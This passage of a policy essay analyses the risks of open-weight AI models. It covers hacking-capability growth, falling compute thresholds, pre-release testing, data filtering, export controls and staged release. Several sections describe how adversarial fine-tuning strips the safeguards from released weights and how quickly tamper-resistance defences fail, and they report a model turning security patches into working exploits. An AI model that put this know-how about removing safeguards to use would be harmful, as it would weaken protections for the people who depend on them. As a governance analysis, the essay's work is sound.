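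Blanco also relays a reply from the commentator Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it covers less than six weeks, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

### What a constant lag protects

With a constant lag, the open tier never catches up, but it passes every level that the frontier passes and rises just as fast.

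Hacking ability gives this a scale, because researchers can measure it by how long a task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of task the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With a lag of six months, the closed leader can then always handle tasks

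$$2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

times as long as the open tier can. Lyptus put both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which makes the leader's advantage a factor of exactly two.

We assume that a model becomes seriously dangerous once it can carry out attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and that the closed frontier starts at attacks that would take 4 hours.

| Month | Closed frontier (hours) | Open tier (hours) | Which tiers are past 40 hours |
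|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.7 | Neither |
| 6 | 9.7 | 4.0 | Neither |
| 12 | 23 | 9.7 | Neither |
| 18 | 57 | 23 | Closed |
| 24 | 138 | 57 | Both |

The closed frontier crosses the line after about 15.6 months and the open tier after 21.6. At month 24 the leader is at 138 hours and the open tier is at 57. The gap has grown from about 2 hours at the start to 81, so a company or government that cares about its relative position has lost nothing. But the leader's advantage doesn't help someone defending a hospital's network, because anyone can now download a 57-hour model.

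The table also suggests that when the danger level is well above what any model can do, slowing the leaders protects people from open models better than holding the open developers further back. Doubling the lag to a year, while the frontier keeps its pace, postpones the open tier's crossing by six months, to month 27.6. Halving the frontier's pace postpones the closed tier's crossing to month 31.2, and the open tier can't cross before then even if its lag disappears. This weakens the case for restricting open release while letting closed developers race ahead.

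An open tier limited to small models would lag further behind the frontier than the best open models do. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If the lag is a full year, a size limit would move the crossing in this example from month 21.6 to month 27.6. The six-month delay is a real benefit, but small models would still reach that point.

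Defenders can use the interval between the two crossings, as they did with Mythos Preview. But after finding a flaw they still have to fix it, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published those fixes, but users had not yet received them.

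## Repairs to the open tier and their costs

A fixed compute threshold admits stronger models every year. Lawmakers could hold the open tier at roughly the same level of ability by lowering the threshold on a schedule. If it starts at *T*₀ and they divide it by *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{r^{t}}$$

Anson Ho guessed that algorithmic progress, including post-training, was 10x a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in two years to keep the same limit on capability. The training times below assume that chips run as efficiently as in MIRI's calculation.

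| Years after the start | Threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | On one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 10^23 | 73 days | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 117 days |
| 3 | 10^21 | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 4 | 10^20 | 1.8 hours | 28 hours |

### Enforcing a falling threshold

A rule about publishing needs less policing than a rule about training, because a regulator can find the published file. But the file shows only how many parameters a model has, not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so nobody can work out the training compute from the file alone. A company can open its records to an auditor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes cryptographic "proof of training", which would let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the details private.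 An anonymous uploader will offer neither records nor proof. Hosting sites could refuse models that come without a record, but people would still share them by other means.

At first this hardly matters, because few people can secretly train a model above 10^24 FLOP. After two years, anyone with 16 H100s can exceed the threshold in a little over a week, and after four years, one chip can do it in about a day. Inspectors can't monitor that many machines, so MIRI's draft also restricts research.

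Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to build the monitoring into the hardware. Chips would attest to what they had run and limit how much computing anyone could do without that attestation. He acknowledges problems with older hardware, scale and civil liberties. Older hardware looks like the worst of these with a falling threshold, because the H100s people already own will be enough to cross it.

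Lawmakers also have to guess the rate of progress when they set the schedule, and any error compounds. Suppose they assume 10x a year and the true rate is 3x. After two years the compute needed for a given capability has fallen 9-fold and the threshold 100-fold, so the rule is 11 times stricter than they intended, and after four years it is 123 times stricter. If the true rate is 20x, the rule is 4 times too loose after two years and 16 times too loose after four. Regular reviews would help, though researchers can't yet measure the rate well enough to correct the schedule precisely.

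Most of the burden would fall on universities and small companies. Qwen3-4B took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a laboratory that repeated that run could publish the result only during the first 24 days of the schedule. The threshold should at least depend on when a developer trained the model, because a better data filter invented in 2027 won't make Llama 2 13B, which was trained with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, any better at predicting text.

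A falling threshold, however, addresses only the falling cost of training a new model. People can still apply new post-training methods to old weights. The threshold also misses distillation from a larger teacher, unless the rule counts the teacher's compute.

### How long a test result lasts

A regulator who tests each model before release doesn't have to guess how much ability a given amount of compute produces. The test covers whatever the model can do at the time, whether the ability came from better algorithms, better data or training on a closed model's outputs.

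The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Zhipu and the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, sets out a detailed version of this idea. It proposes judging an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning. It also proposes a lower danger threshold than for a closed model, since a release reaches every kind of user at once and the developer can't turn any of them away. Both rules answer MIRI's objection about later training better than an ordinary test does.

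Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the manner of release. This is sensible for a developer's next version. But once weights are public, other people can change the model on their own machines, and the developer can't recall the weights if a new test goes badly. Developers therefore have to forecast how much the model could improve when they first assess it.

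Zhipu's own models show how hard that forecast is. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by about two months, with the same base model and more post-training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news article, gives these scores from the model card:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (using them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
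| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

A tester who allowed for GLM-5.2's scores to double would have been nearly right about ExploitBench but would have greatly underestimated the gains on ExploitGym and Terminal Bench. Few outsiders have Zhipu's staff, chips and practice tasks, so most would have needed longer to achieve the same gains. But the base model could already support GLM-5.3's performance when Zhipu released GLM-5.2.

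A rough calculation gives the shelf life of a more cautious verdict. Suppose the danger level is again attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and a regulator approves a model that can manage 10 hours. Two doublings separate them. Take AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the best models, and suppose that a single set of weights improves 52% as fast, the figure Ivanov found for open models with equally good base models. That is a stretch, but the margin then lasts

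$$2 \times \frac{4.7}{0.52} \approx 18\ \text{months}$$

Ivanov's uncertainty interval runs from about 12 to 27 months, so a fourfold margin might last a year or two, while the copies last indefinitely. A regulator could demand a wider margin, but it would then reject more models that would never have hurt anyone.

Most current releases lack even a short-lived verdict of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning and testing it before release. Such tests require money and scarce expertise, which a large company can provide more easily than a university. Tse and colleagues propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This would help small developers, but which models qualify would change as the frontier moves.

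### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can also try to publish a model that is hard to make dangerous. The most successful method so far is to filter the pre-training data, so that the model never learns a hazardous subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a 2025 experiment with EleutherAI and Oxford in which filtering was over ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. The filtered models lost little ability on other subjects.

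Filtering is also cheap. According to Casper and colleagues, the multi-stage filter in that experiment used less than 1% of the model's training compute. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which cost around a million dollars in 2025, the filter would cost under $10,000. It also removed many harmless documents, so the people who lose most are probably biologists who wanted an open model that knew their field well.

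Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole areas of science or engineering, and poorly on narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. One version of filtering had little effect in gpt-oss. Hacking is a particular problem because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much stricter filtering.

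A model can use information about a subject it wasn't trained on. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave them a textbook or paper containing the answer. A person without training in biology would probably be worse than an expert at finding such material, and the same may be true of a model, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

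Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that already has dangerous knowledge and tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. Defences have performed much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams tested such defences, the best held for several hundred training steps (updates to the weights). Ordinary safety training and "unlearning" (training a model to forget) failed within dozens of steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

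Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a tenfold improvement in resistance might not stop anyone. Finding suitable training data may be a greater obstacle, though nobody knows how great. Tse and colleagues mention a newer idea of confining chosen abilities to separate modules during pre-training and leaving them out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

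Filtering is still worth doing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, call it currently the hardest safeguard to remove. But it addresses absolute harm in a few subjects and does little to reduce the leakage of agentic capability. Developers can remove virology from a model's training data without ruining its ability to program, but they can't remove planning, computer code and tool use and still have a general-purpose model that people want.

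### Controlling chips and cloud services instead

Governments could leave publication alone and restrict the hardware. Khawam (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

He begins with the June export order against Anthropic, which covered any foreign person's access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even from inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards.

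Export law fits this case poorly. It assumes that something crosses a border, but Tech Policy Press notes that a hosted model's weights stay on American servers while users abroad only get access. The Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. Published weights do cross borders, but nobody can practically contain them. An export licence for an open model would require its developer to verify every user's identity, which Just Security argues would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Licensing weights may also conflict with the American constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

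Export controls on chips avoid most of these difficulties because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist. Renting had become the obvious way around the chip controls, since a Chinese company could use American chips in a third country without importing any.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out two main changes for AI companies:

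1. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
2. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too, because of the risk that somebody will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting.

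These controls address the parts of the objection that depend on large amounts of compute. They can make it harder for a rival to train the next frontier model, test new methods at full size or run thousands of agents. They do very little about a model that is already public. The reasoning upgrade to Llama 3 405B needed about two hours of computing on 16 H100s, which is an insignificant amount for any data centre.

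Smuggling weakens the controls further. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price MIRI used for its 16-chip cluster, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to train a 10^24 FLOP model in a little over two days if somebody put them all in one cluster. That would still be a small cluster by the leading companies' standards, so the controls can hold back a competitor for the frontier but fail to stop a determined group working well behind it.

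The burden falls on chip makers, cloud companies and customers in the five newly restricted countries. A Brazilian company needs a licence for chips that an American company operating in Brazil may be able to buy without one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for governments to abandon export controls that miss their aims and do serious unintended damage. That is a fair test, but the November rule is too new to judge by it.

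### Letting defenders go first

A developer that delays release accepts that a capability will spread and tries to use the time before it does. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues credit it with giving defenders a head start. An open developer can also delay releasing its weights, as Zhipu did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Zhipu, describe this as a staged release in which vetted security partners got access first.

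Two weeks was not long. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and after they write a fix, users still have to install it. Suppose half the remaining users install a fix every 30 days. The share still exposed after a delay of *D* days is then

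$$2^{-D/30}$$

After 14 days that is 72%, and after five months it is 3%. The 30-day figure is invented, and some equipment never gets an update, but a delay clearly has to last months to protect ordinary users.

The developer can still earn some income while it holds the weights. Subscribers could use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's coding service by the day after the announcement, before the company had released the weights. Some subscribers could misuse the model, though Zhipu could in principle watch for this and close their accounts. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give outsiders more access than this without handing over the complete model. Encryption would let people hold a copy they couldn't run without the developer, but it is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's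 server is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

Delay works only against dangers that somebody can fix in the time available. It suits software flaws reasonably well, but would do little against biological weapons if Amodei is right that a defence against a pandemic virus takes several years. It also fails if another company publishes an equally capable model during the wait, in which case the most cautious developer loses customers and may gain no safety. Defenders outside the first group, such as a hospital or a small software project, have to wait for other people's fixes and then face the same attackers as everyone else.

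### Where the users would go

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights without providing a governed alternative may move the danger somewhere less visible. Most countries can't train a leading model. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of the regions that offered suitable chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A downloaded model is therefore one of the few ways most governments can get capable AI that they can run and adapt themselves.

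If that route closes, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, institutions to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some demand to move to suppliers outside Western rules. Auditors would then see less of what people do with AI, and a few countries would have more power over everyone else.

The June order supports the point about dependence, since one letter from Washington cut off customers worldwide from Fable 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes from the order's reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Just Security likewise expects that closing American open models would send users to Chinese ones, probably without slowing China. Chinese models can also create dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling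 the services around them.

The evidence that use would move into *unsupervised* settings is weaker. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace bans, but those tools include hosted services whose providers can monitor use. The smuggling case is about chips, and neither it nor the survey measures what people do when a government withdraws open weights, which no large country has yet tried.

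People who favour restriction have a good answer to this part of the argument. A downloaded model is already unsupervised. Gomes himself observes that software for running models at home separates their use from the monitoring that a cloud service allows. Users who give up a private copy of Qwen for a paid account become easier to supervise, and those who keep it are no harder to supervise than before. Advocates can add that the ability of the best model a malicious user can get matters more than the number of displaced users. A restriction that leaves determined people with last year's model has achieved something, even if they all evade it.

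They also have an answer about foreign suppliers, but it depends on an international agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would bind both the United States and China, and would let people keep the models they already have. Beijing may also restrict its developers for its own reasons. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts were already warning in July of a possible regulatory shift.

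The concern about dependence is harder to answer. Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more use visible to auditors, and someone who favours restriction could accept that. But a foreign government can still close a subsidised account, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. A Brazilian ministry would need a guarantee of access that neither the United States nor China could withdraw alone. Gomes proposes an international institution somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could give that guarantee only if the countries with most of the chips agreed to give up some control over who uses them.
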